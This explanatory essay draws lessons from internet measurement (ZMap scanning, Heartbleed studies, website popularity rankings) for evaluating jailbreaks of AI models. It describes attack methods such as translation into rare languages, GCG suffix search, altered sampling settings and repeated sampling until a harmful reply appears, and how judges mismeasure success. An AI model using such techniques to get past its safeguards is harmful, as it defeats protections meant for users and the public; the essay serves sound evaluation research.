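# What internet security measurement can teach research on AI jailbreaks and misuse

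## What do internet measurement and jailbreak research each measure?

Internet measurement is the empirical study of networks, websites and their users by scanning, crawling or observing traffic. Researchers measure things that nobody keeps a register of, such as how many servers run outdated software, which countries block which websites, and how quickly operators install security fixes. Jailbreak research is a younger field that studies AI models such as those behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a phishing website, and often add filters around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers test how often jailbreaks work, on which models, and whether a new safeguard makes a difference.

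Both groups usually study systems that belong to someone else. No central organization has complete records of the internet. In *The tricky science of Internet measurement*, written for the network company Cloudflare, Fayed calls the internet "remarkably opaque" because its networks have unrelated owners who rarely report what happens inside them. Outside researchers therefore have to find their own ways to measure it.

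### Active and passive measurement

In an active measurement, the researcher does something to provoke a response. A scan sends a small message, called a probe, to many addresses and records which ones answer. A crawl uses an automated program to load web pages and store what comes back. In a passive measurement, the researcher only observes, for example by recording traffic crossing a link, reading a web server's request logs, or logging the connections that arrive at a honeypot, a decoy machine with no legitimate users. Active measurements are easy to aim and control, as Fayed explains, but hard and often costly to scale. Passive ones need fewer resources, but the observer has to be in the right place at the right time.

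Passive data also don't come with an explanation. On 28 February 2022, four days into the Russian invasion of Ukraine, Cloudflare's logs showed web requests from Lviv rising three- to fourfold. Crowds were converging on the city, which had the last train station on the way west out of the country. The logs could not show this cause, which an employee eventually found on the BBC. The rise could have been mistaken for a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic that overwhelms its target, although the company's defences had flagged no attack and the requests came from many networks in a single city, which is unusual for one.

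The best-known tool for active measurement is ZMap, a free program for scanning the whole IPv4 address space, which Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman introduced in *ZMap* (2013). IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing schemes, has about 4.3 billion addresses. In 2010, a survey of encrypted websites by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took three machines about three months. ZMap and a companion program could collect the same kind of data from one machine in under 10 hours. Just scanning the address space on one port, a number that identifies a particular service on a machine, took under 45 minutes.

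ZMap is fast mostly because it keeps almost no record of its probes and doesn't resend them, whereas Nmap, the standard scanner at the time, tracks each probe and sends another if no answer comes. ZMap steps through the addresses in a random order that it computes as it goes, multiplying the current address by a suitably chosen number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 4,294,967,311, a prime slightly larger than 2³². This guarantees that it reaches every address once before returning to the start, and it spreads the probes so that no single network receives a burst. Each probe also carries a code computed from the target's address. A genuine reply reflects that code, so ZMap can identify it without storing anything.

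By default, ZMap sends one probe to each address, so it can miss machines. There is no complete list of responsive machines to check against, so Durumeric and colleagues estimated the total by sending up to 25 probes to each address in random 1% samples. The number of responding machines leveled off after about eight probes. If that plateau is the true total, a single probe finds 97.9% of them. The hit rate also varied by about 3% in either direction with the time of day.

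The estimate turned out slightly optimistic. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports later work showing that a single probe misses about 2.7% of web servers. Scanning from two or three well-separated places works better than sending more probes from the same place, because those probes are often lost together. What had looked like a complete count therefore covered only what one network in Michigan could reach. The paper also identifies 307 research papers that rest directly on ZMap data, and attributes to ZMap 35% of internet-wide scan packets of the most common type in early 2024, most of them from security companies and cloud providers. The 35% figure comes from passive measurement with a "network telescope", a block of unused addresses where researchers record any traffic that arrives.

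A jailbreak test is also an active measurement. It provokes a reply, which shows what a model can be made to produce. It cannot show how much people actually use the model for harmful ends (misuse). The evidence of misuse is in usage logs, and the company that runs a commercial model holds those logs.

### How the field formed

Engineers have measured networks since the internet began, but Fiebig (2023), in *Crisis, Ethics, Reliability & a measurement.network*, dates measurement as a distinct sub-discipline to the late 1990s and considers it established by the first Internet Measurement Workshop in 2001. According to ACM SIGCOMM's official history, *Internet Measurement Conference (IMC)*, the workshop began because good measurement papers were hard to publish and researchers were frustrated with how SIGCOMM's annual networking conference treated such papers. Sixty people attended the first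 workshop, in San Francisco, and by 2003 it had become an open conference with 114 attendees. The call for papers from ACM SIGCOMM (2001) already listed calibration, privacy and the retesting of earlier findings among its topics, so there was some interest in checking the field's own work from the start.

Three years later, Paxson's *Strategies for Sound Internet Measurement* (2004) gave newcomers a text they could learn this from. It separates the limits of a tool's design and the errors the tool makes in use from misconception, which is Paxson's term for measuring something other than what you think you are measuring. He considers misconception potentially the most serious of these problems. In one of his examples, a colleague timed a complete exchange with a machine 100 milliseconds away and found that it took 10 milliseconds. The colleague later discovered that the machine had been switched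 off. A hidden proxy on the local network had intercepted the connection and answered in the machine's place, so he had accurately timed an exchange with the proxy.

Paxson recommends calibration as the main defence. He advises researchers to look at extreme values and suspicious repetitions, check that the data has the properties it must have, and measure the same thing in a second way. In one of his own datasets, which he had assumed measured human behaviour, a broken modem had triggered nearly 2,000 remote logins at intervals of 180.436 seconds, give or take 0.002 seconds. Once he removed those logins, the rest fitted the statistical model he was testing.

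Paxson also recommends keeping metadata, the record of how, when and with what settings somebody took a measurement, with the data, because good data get reused for purposes nobody foresaw. He advises researchers to keep the raw data and one master script that rebuilds every result from them, so that they can trace each published figure back to the first measurement. Without that, researchers often cannot reproduce their own paper when they return to it months later. While preparing the final copy of one of his own papers, Paxson found an error of a factor of two and had to halve the paper's performance claims.

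### How a jailbreak test runs

A tester begins with a set of base prompts, which are harmful requests with no trickery in them. An attack may change each prompt, for example by rewording it, translating it or adding text, or it may leave the prompt alone and change the model's settings. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another AI model, then decides whether the model's reply counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of base prompts for which the attack counts as successful.

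Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out this breakdown formally and point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. An ASR is a share of goals, so a tester who needs fifty attempts to get one harmful answer may record the same full success as a tester who needs one. They also found that published definitions of the rate were frequently ambiguous and that the code released with papers often didn't include the calculation. Readers can rarely fix these problems afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in fine detail, so an audit trail like Paxson's would have helped.

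*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, to test eight attacks on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Three judges assessed the replies. The simplest searched for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if it found none. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger AI model with written instructions to judge whether a reply refused and rate how specific and convincing it was.

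One of the attacks translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the phrase search counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the AI judge 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of eight under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under the AI judge. Nguyen and colleagues then read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives no help. The models are small and old, so the rates have little bearing on current systems. The gap between the judges matters more, and it is an example of what Paxson calls misconception, because a search for missing refusals was taken as a measurement of harm.

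### A scan beside a jailbreak test

The most similar test in internet measurement is a scan for a known flaw. Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a bug in OpenSSL, which many web servers used to encrypt connections. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues set out to count the vulnerable servers.

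| Step | Heartbleed scan | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The million most popular websites in the Alexa ranking; random 1% samples of public IPv4 addresses | 50 harmful requests, each put to three models |
| Instrument | A modified ZMap sends a message that sound servers discard and flawed ones answer | Eight attacks that alter the requests |
| Classification | An answer means vulnerable, no answer means safe | A judge assesses the content of the reply |
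| Repetition | Regular scans over weeks, to follow patching | From one to 25 replies per request, depending on the attack |
| Consequences for others | Probes reach strangers' machines; the team skips networks that had asked for removal | None during the test on the researchers' own copies; others may reuse a published attack |

The first scan of popular sites, within 48 hours of the announcement, found that 11% of those with encryption were still vulnerable. Internet measurement and jailbreak research follow broadly similar steps, but they differ, first in the populations they sample. Researchers can estimate results for all IPv4 addresses from a random 1% sample because they have a complete list to draw from, but there is no such list of harmful requests.

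The Heartbleed scanner marked each server as safe unless it found evidence otherwise, so a vulnerable server was recorded as safe when its test timed out. The phrase search in the jailbreak test has the same fault in the opposite direction, since it records a success unless it finds a refusal. Durumeric and colleagues could estimate the scanner's error because it never wrongly reported a server as vulnerable. A server that looked safe in April and vulnerable in May must therefore have been misread in April, assuming that nobody removes a security fix. From such comparisons they put the rate of false negatives between 6.5% and 10.5%, and could allow for it. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparable way to estimate their error, because disagreement between judges does not reveal which of them is wrong. That would take independent labels for the individual replies. Labeling requires a judgment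 about meaning, so people would first have to agree on what counts as harmful help, whereas the scan only had to detect whether a server had answered.

Repeating a measurement also has different effects in the two fields. When a server seems to change its answer between probes, the usual cause is a lost packet or a timeout, and the flaw is either there or not. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply with the same request a minute later. In the main test, one of the three models, Llama 2, gave one reply to each unaltered request, and no judge counted any successes. Nguyen and colleagues then collected 100 replies to each of the same requests. Without any jailbreak, the success rate rose to 100% by the phrase search and 50% by the AI judge, although some of the replies were incoherent. ZMap's results levelled off with extra probes,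 at a value that could be treated as the truth. With a language model, extra replies keep raising the count as long as any remaining request has some chance of success, so the result depends partly on how many replies the tester collects.

The Heartbleed study also used passive measurement. The team searched traffic recordings from four sites and found no sign of attacks before the announcement. After it, they found attempts from almost 700 sources, the first within a day. Outsiders who study a commercial AI model generally have no recordings of past traffic to search.

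### Which field should jailbreak research learn from?

The case for learning from internet measurement is that its researchers are outsiders who study large, changing, privately run systems where attackers are also active. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists the obstacles they face: the scale of the network, an architecture that was not built for observation, companies' business concerns and users' privacy. Most of these would apply to AI models with little change. Durumeric and colleagues also note that two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, built the scanning tool ZMap into their malware between 2021 and 2023. A published jailbreak can likewise be used by both researchers and attackers.

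Other researchers draw lessons for AI evaluation from fields outside internet security. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw on transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. They want tests that track performance in real use, and point to the US database of adverse vaccine events, which helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to changed dosage advice for young males. They also want measures that improve over time, as they did in car safety, where the focus moved from blaming drivers to rating a car's "crashworthiness" and later widened to include pedestrians. Finally, they want institutions with money and authority, modeled on the US agencies that test drugs and cars. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow from clinical trials and from measurement theory in social science. They argue that comparing an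 attack that gets hundreds of tries with one that gets a single try is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

These fields are better than internet measurement at defining what they measure. Social scientists have long had to define contested concepts before counting them, while someone scanning for open ports hardly needs a theory of what "open" means. Weidinger and colleagues also report that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took the interaction between people and the system into account, a problem that more scanning would not solve. But much of the success they describe came from compulsion, since manufacturers have to report adverse events and regulators can have defective cars recalled. Internet measurement developed without such powers and relied on what outsiders could see, which is closer to the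 position of an academic who tests a chatbot. Drug trials also don't usually face an opponent who searches the results for weak points. Internet measurement is therefore the better guide to working from outside among adversaries, though it offers little help in deciding what counts as a harmful answer.

Internet measurement and jailbreak research also differ in access. Any machine can send a packet to any public address, and the ZMap team needed no account with the networks it scanned. A query to a commercial model goes through the provider, under an account and on the provider's terms. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a Stanford suite of tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for the commercial ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the testers use their models for free. The provider can also watch the test arrive, change the model halfway through, or close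 the account, which cuts the researcher off from all of its models. Network owners can block a scanner too, but each can hide only its own network. Even in the worst cases that Durumeric and colleagues describe, blocking hid less than 5% of the services a scanner was looking for.

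## Which websites or prompts does a result speak for?

Unlike IPv4 addresses, websites have no complete public list from which to draw a random sample, because many national registries restrict access to the domain names they manage. Researchers measuring how common a security practice is on the web therefore usually study the top thousand or top million sites in a popularity ranking. The ranking becomes their sampling frame, the list from which a study takes its items, and strictly, the result applies only to the sites on that list.

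### How much the choice of ranking matters

The Alexa top million was the standard website ranking for more than a decade. Alexa, an Amazon subsidiary, ranked sites mainly by the page visits of people who had installed its browser extension. Cisco Umbrella ranks names by how many machines look them up through its DNS service, which translates names such as example.org into addresses. Majestic ranks sites by the number of networks that host a link to them. None of the three companies fully discloses its method.

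In *A Long Way to the Top* (2018), Scheitle, Hohlfeld and colleagues searched 687 networking and security papers from 2017 and found 69 that used a top list, nearly always Alexa's. In 45 of the 69, a different list could have changed the results. Only two papers gave the dates of both the list download and the measurement.

Scheitle and colleagues reduced every entry to its base domain, so that mail.example.org counted as example.org, and found that the three lists of a million shared only about 99,000 domains. The top thousand entries of the three lists shared 47. The researchers then ran the same measurements on each list and on about 157 million domains ending in .com, .net or .org.

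| Share of domains that… | All .com, .net, .org | Alexa million | Umbrella million | Majestic million | Alexa top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| support encrypted connections | 36.7% | 74.7% | 43.1% | 62.9% | 89.6% |
| support IPv6, the newer addressing scheme | 4.1% | 12.9% | 14.8% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| use a content delivery network | 1.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% | 2.6% | 27.5% |
| do not exist | 0.8% | 0.1% | 11.5% | 2.7% | about 0% |

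In May 2018, most domains on Alexa's list of popular domains supported encryption, but most on Umbrella's list did not. This is partly because Umbrella's list includes advertising servers, the machines behind phone apps, and misspelled names. They make the list because computers look them up, even though nobody visits them as websites.

Scheitle and colleagues conclude that using top lists inflates results, often by a factor of ten, and they are right when the claim is about the whole web. But their comparison group is also skewed, because it covers less than half of all registered domains and gives an abandoned page the same weight as Google. Popular sites are the better population for studying what ordinary users encounter, provided the list contains them.

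The date on which a study downloads its list also matters. Until January 2018, about 21,000 of the million entries in Alexa's list changed each day. The figure then jumped to 483,000 without any announcement. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018) worked out in *Tranco* that Alexa had switched from a longer average to a single day of data, and the company confirmed it. The effect on any one percentage was often small. But a study that followed the list for a year would have measured 13.5 million different domains, so an apparent trend in security could reflect which sites had entered or left the list.

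### Manipulation and the Tranco list

Le Pochat and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could get a site onto the lists. They sent Alexa forged reports of visits to their own test domains. About one in five worked, and a single request could be enough for a place in the top million. They estimated that 1,000 page views would lift a site to rank 10,000. On Umbrella, lookups from a thousand addresses gave a domain a rank of around 200,000, and on Majestic, $500 of purchased links got a domain listed. Their domain never appeared on a fourth list, Quantcast, probably because that list updated slowly. In an experiment that began in January 2022, described in *Crawling to the Top*, Xie and Li (2024) could still push test domains into the top 10,000 of both Alexa and Umbrella.

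Scammers have a reason to manipulate popularity rankings, because some security tools treat popular sites as safe. The companies under study may have a reason too. Some advertising and analytics firms track people by "fingerprinting" their browsers and would rather not appear in a privacy study. Such a firm could stay out by pushing other sites up the ranking until every site that carried its script dropped off the bottom. Using data from two earlier privacy studies, Le Pochat and colleagues calculated that the easiest firm to hide from the top million would need to promote 7,032 domains, and the easiest to hide from the top thousand would need to promote only 24. They were not describing an observed case, but their calculation shows that the subjects of a study can influence who gets studied.

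Tranco is a website ranking that originally combined four existing lists over 30 days. Each day, a site gets one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and Tranco adds up the points across lists and days. One day at rank 11,091 on one list is worth about as much as thirty days at rank 332,778. In October 2018, either would have just put a new domain into Tranco's top million, so forging a place there took far more work than on Alexa. Less than 0.6% of the combined list changed per day.

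Tranco also gives every list a permanent identifier, so a reader can retrieve the exact list of sites a study used. For example, the record for list XJYZN (Tranco, 2025) gives its five sources and the 30 days it covers, from 23 February to 24 March 2025. Alexa is no longer a source because Amazon retired it in 2022. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues report on the project's website, *A Research-Oriented Top Sites Ranking Hardened Against Manipulation*, that over 600 academic publications have used or cited the ranking.

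### Checking the lists against real traffic

A list can be stable and hard to manipulate and still contain the wrong sites. Ruth, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Toppling Top Lists*, were the first who could test this directly, because they worked with Cloudflare, whose servers handle the traffic of about a quarter of the top sites. They kept only Cloudflare's customers from each list and compared them with the same number of the busiest sites in Cloudflare's logs for February 2022. They scored the match by dividing the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 sites that share 90 score 0.82.

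Ruth and colleagues used seven definitions of "busiest", including all requests, requests for the home page and distinct visitor addresses. These matched one another only moderately, at roughly 0.3 to 0.8, but all seven put the top lists in the same order of accuracy. The most accurate was the Chrome User Experience Report (CrUX), which Google compiles from the browsing of Chrome users who agree to share it. CrUX scored between 0.23 and 0.43, depending on the definition, compared with 0.17 to 0.29 for Umbrella and 0.13 to 0.19 for Alexa. Tranco scored in the middle of the lists it combined. Of the Cloudflare sites in Alexa's top 10,000, 27% belonged at least two size brackets further down, for example outside the top 100,000, compared with 1% for CrUX.

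The errors were systematic. Adult sites had about a quarter of the odds of other sites of appearing on Alexa's list, probably because people visit them in private windows, where browser extensions are off by default. All the lists matched Japanese browsing poorly. Tranco averages the lists, which reduces errors that differ from list to list but not errors they share. It therefore still underrepresented adult and gambling sites, while government sites had more than 17 times the odds of other sites of being included.

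Cloudflare's customers are not a random sample either, and they include none of the ten most popular sites. Tranco added CrUX as a source in August 2023, so the current version may well do better than the one Ruth and colleagues tested.

### Prompt sets as sampling frames

Jailbreak researchers similarly take their base prompts from published sets. Zou and colleagues' AdvBench (2023) has about 500 harmful requests, which they produced with the help of an uncensored language model. Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench (2024) has 510, of which 110 come with an image. Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench has 100, some new and some taken from the other two sets, so a result on JailbreakBench doesn't independently confirm one on AdvBench. All three sets are in English, so a model's average on them doesn't directly measure how it responds to requests in Hindi or Swahili.

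These sets have a deeper problem than the website rankings had, because they don't estimate any real traffic. A prompt set contains the requests its authors thought of, in whatever proportions they chose. Alexa at least tried to estimate how many people visit a site, and Ruth and colleagues could eventually check how accurate it was.

The proportions of each type of request in a test set can decide the result. Suppose a model complies with 40% of requests for forbidden adult content and 2% of requests for help with fraud. A set with equal numbers of each gives an ASR of 21%. If nine out of ten harmful requests in real use concern fraud and the rest concern adult content, the rate in use is 5.8%. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related point about comparing types of harm. A model may look weaker on hate speech than on adult content only because the hate speech prompts were harder. The comparison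 would be meaningful if both groups of prompts reflected the requests people actually send.

#### Prompts that aren't harmful

A prompt set can also contain requests that don't belong there. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. When Chu and colleagues first tried the prompts without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% to 94% did.

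The result may reflect harmless prompts rather than unsafe models. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering either would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many asked whether the model *could* help with something forbidden, such as building a system for political lobbying, without asking it to do so. A model that answers "yes" and describes the general steps hasn't necessarily violated the policy.

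Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. But only one of the ten prompts is a clear violation, so it can account for at most ten percentage points of that rate. The rest must come from borderline or harmless requests.

The auditors classified the prompts themselves, and someone else might sort the seven borderline ones differently, but the original conclusion would hold only under a very generous reading. The website rankings also contained unsuitable entries, but these distorted results in the opposite direction. When a study counts tracking scripts per site, a dead domain counts as zero and lowers the average, whereas a harmless prompt that gets an answer counts as a successful attack and raises the attack success rate.

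#### What safety benchmarks leave out

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that cover bias and toxic language as well as jailbreaks. They classed 170 (81%) as testing only known risks with predefined triggers. Another 33 searched for new versions of known risks, and only two looked for unforeseen risks. Most of the benchmarks (186, or 89%) relied on fixed data, and 143 (68%) relied on single exchanges, although people usually talk to chatbots over several turns. Only 72 stated which risks they left out. These counts depend on how Yu and colleagues coded each benchmark, but the imbalance is so large that some misclassification wouldn't change it much.

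Zeng and colleagues tried to build a better frame for the benchmark AIR 2024 by deriving categories of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. They then checked three earlier benchmarks against these categories. The most comprehensive covered 71% of the detailed categories. The main gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. This approach is an improvement because readers can see what the list is supposed to cover and what is missing. However, language models wrote most of the prompts, which people then reviewed, and the rules cover only harms that regulators and companies have already thought of.

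### Which of Tranco's remedies carry over?

Jailbreak researchers can easily adopt permanent identifiers for their prompt sets. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 requests from AdvBench, and anyone repeating their work needs to know which 50. Researchers can also remove bad entries, as web measurement does. Tranco offers filters for dead and malicious sites, and checking 160 prompts by hand against a written policy serves the same purpose.

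Averaging works for Tranco because each source is a rough estimate of popularity, so some of the errors cancel. It doesn't work for AdvBench and HarmBench because they don't estimate any common quantity. Pooling them gives a longer list that counts shared requests twice and is no closer to the requests people really make. Using several sets is still worthwhile if researchers report each result separately. If a ranking of models flips from one set to the next, it deserves about as little trust as the claims about encryption that depended on the choice of Alexa or Umbrella.

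The closest thing to web traffic would be a sample of real conversations. Yu and colleagues recommend drawing prompts from such conversations and weighting failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs. In their example, systems with similar benchmark scores differed about tenfold in their implied risk in use. Privacy limits what companies can share from their logs. Prompts from forums where people trade jailbreaks are easier to get, but they come only from the people who post there.

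### Average-case and worst-case claims

Even a perfect sample of real requests would answer only some questions about jailbreaks. An average-case claim is about a rate in a population, for example that a model complies with 3% of the fraud requests it receives. A worst-case claim is about whether something can happen at all, for example that nobody with a week and an ordinary account can get instructions for a nerve agent.

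A sampling frame can support a claim about the average case if the sample is random or the researcher can correct for its bias. It gives very little support to a claim that a model is safe in the worst case. Suppose a tester draws 400 prompts at random from some population and none succeeds. With 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. If it were that high, an attacker who sent 1,000 random prompts from the same population would almost certainly succeed at least once. Real attackers also do better than random, because they adjust prompts that nearly worked and share what they find. AdvBench and HarmBench aren't random samples of any population, so testers who use them can't strictly claim even the 0.75% limit.

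It's much easier to show that a model is *unsafe* in the worst case, because one real success is enough, wherever the prompt came from. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and their criticism doesn't extend to red teaming (adversarial testing) that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour.

Someone might object that representativeness is irrelevant to security, because a defence is judged by how well it stops attackers rather than average users, and an attacker needs only one way in. On this view, the literature on top lists is about a problem that jailbreak researchers don't have.

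The objection holds when the claim is only that a model can be broken, or when a harm is so severe that one success matters more than any rate. For severe harms, a representative sample could even be misleading. Requests for help with a nerve agent are presumably a tiny share of what people send, so a model could fail on every one of them with almost no effect on the average. But most jailbreak papers report percentages, and use them to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard halves the risk. These are claims about average behavior, so ranking eight models by their average on 160 prompts, for example, requires those prompts to be representative.

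Worst-case claims also depend on what the frame contains. A success counts as a break only if the request was harmful, and many of the 160 prompts weren't. A failed search is evidence only about the kinds of prompts that were tried. If the prompts are all in English and none concerns discrimination, finding no successes is no evidence about Hindi or discrimination. For worst-case claims, the list should cover the kinds of harm and the languages that matter, but it needn't match how often people ask about them.

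Most of the evidence for a worst-case claim has to come from details of the search, including who looked, what skills and access they had, how long they spent, and whether they could adapt when something failed. Showing that a model withstood 400 fixed prompts provides little evidence about how it would fare against a determined attacker, especially if those prompts were public and could have been included in its training data. It is better evidence if skilled testers spent a stated number of hours trying to elicit one kind of harm and failed, although this still provides little evidence about attackers with more time or better ideas.

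## When does a jailbreak success rate measure what it claims to?

Suppose a team tests two jailbreaks on the same model and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% for one and 40% for the other. The first did better in that test, but calling it the better jailbreak is a claim about requests and replies the team didn't collect. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a true quantity in a defined population, called the estimand, and ask when two ASRs support a conclusion about their estimands.

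### What a success rate estimates

To define the estimand, a tester needs a threat model with three parts. The success criteria define which replies count as harmful. The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests attackers make, and in what proportions. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, including the number of attempts. Together they define α, the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from that distribution. Testers can't observe α directly, so they use a set of base prompts to approximate the distribution and a judge to approximate the criteria.

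Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) makes sense if two conditions hold, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two ASRs estimate comparable quantities, and that the difference between those quantities bears on the claim. Measurement validity means that each ASR soundly measures the quantity it is meant to estimate. Poorly chosen base prompts and bad judges both undermine validity. Precision alone isn't enough, because a tester could define a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning anything about safety.

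Sampling error adds to these problems. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. More prompts would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct a biased judge.

Small differences in conditions can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B several times, varying details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Papers often omit such details, so two teams can publish what looks like the same rate for different estimands. Readers often have no other measure to use instead. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 28 earlier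 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 assessed attacks by success rate alone.

### One attempt against 392

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak that changes the settings controlling how a model selects its words. They reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the experimental setup and found that the two figures came from very different numbers of attempts. For GCG, the judge evaluated one reply per request. For the new method, Huang's team collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and gave that one to the judge.

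If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, that is about 98%. A request that fails 99 times out of 100 would almost always count as a success for the new method and almost never for GCG. The comparison would lack conceptual coherence even with perfect prompts and a perfect judge.

To measure how much the settings themselves contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings made replies more random.

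Both results can be true because an average doesn't show how success is spread across requests. Suppose that at a setting with little randomness, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% both for a single reply and for the best of 49. If a more random setting gives every request a one-in-five chance on each attempt, the single-reply rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. In the real experiment, greater randomness made success less likely for many requests but raised others from almost zero to a small chance, which is enough when there are many attempts.

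The same arithmetic means that simply repeating a request can rival a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' large comparison and put each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with very random sampling and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Many of the requests were also harmless, so 83% isn't a rate of actual harm. But the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests, and anyone proposing a new jailbreak should have to show that it works better than asking 50 times without one.

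The best of many attempts is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, which a success rate for a single reply would understate. The single-reply rate is better for estimating what happens when someone tries once and gives up. Comparing one attack's single-reply rate with another's best-of-many rate is a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test could have taken the best of 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search. Testers could also publish success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts, so that readers can compare attacks at the number that matters to them.

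### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Equal numbers of attempts don't help if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it flags as successful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags anyway. With one reply per request, a share α of the replies are real successes, and the judge flags TPR × α of them correctly. The remaining 1 − α are failures, to which the judge adds FPR × (1 − α) false alarms. So:

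expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two models that are equally vulnerable and a judge that is equally accurate on both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge flags (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge flags (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
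| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of errors on its replies. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate wouldn't reveal this, because its accuracy is the same for both models.

Real judges do behave like this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that both of their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harm, which rarely happened with other models. The choice of judge also reversed a ranking in that work. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% and 36%. Errors can also vary with the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may produce garbled replies that a judge wrongly flags.

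Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one out of 392. An attack with enough attempts can therefore approach a perfect score against a model that never complies.

### Correcting for the judge

If the two error rates are known, a tester can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

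For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60. Both equal 0.50, as they should. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction fails when the judge is close to guessing. If it flags 55% of successes and 45% of failures, the divisor is only 0.10, so an error of five points in the ASR becomes an error of 50 points in α. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information about which attempts succeeded, so α can't be estimated from them.

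A jailbreak success rate also fails to measure what it claims to when real successes are rare. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) shows this with twelve models of very different sizes, each given 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. On the plain requests, three of the strongest models had an attack success rate of 1.8%. If the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, the corrected rate is 0.9%, half the observed rate. If it wrongly flags more than about 1.8% of failures, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible.

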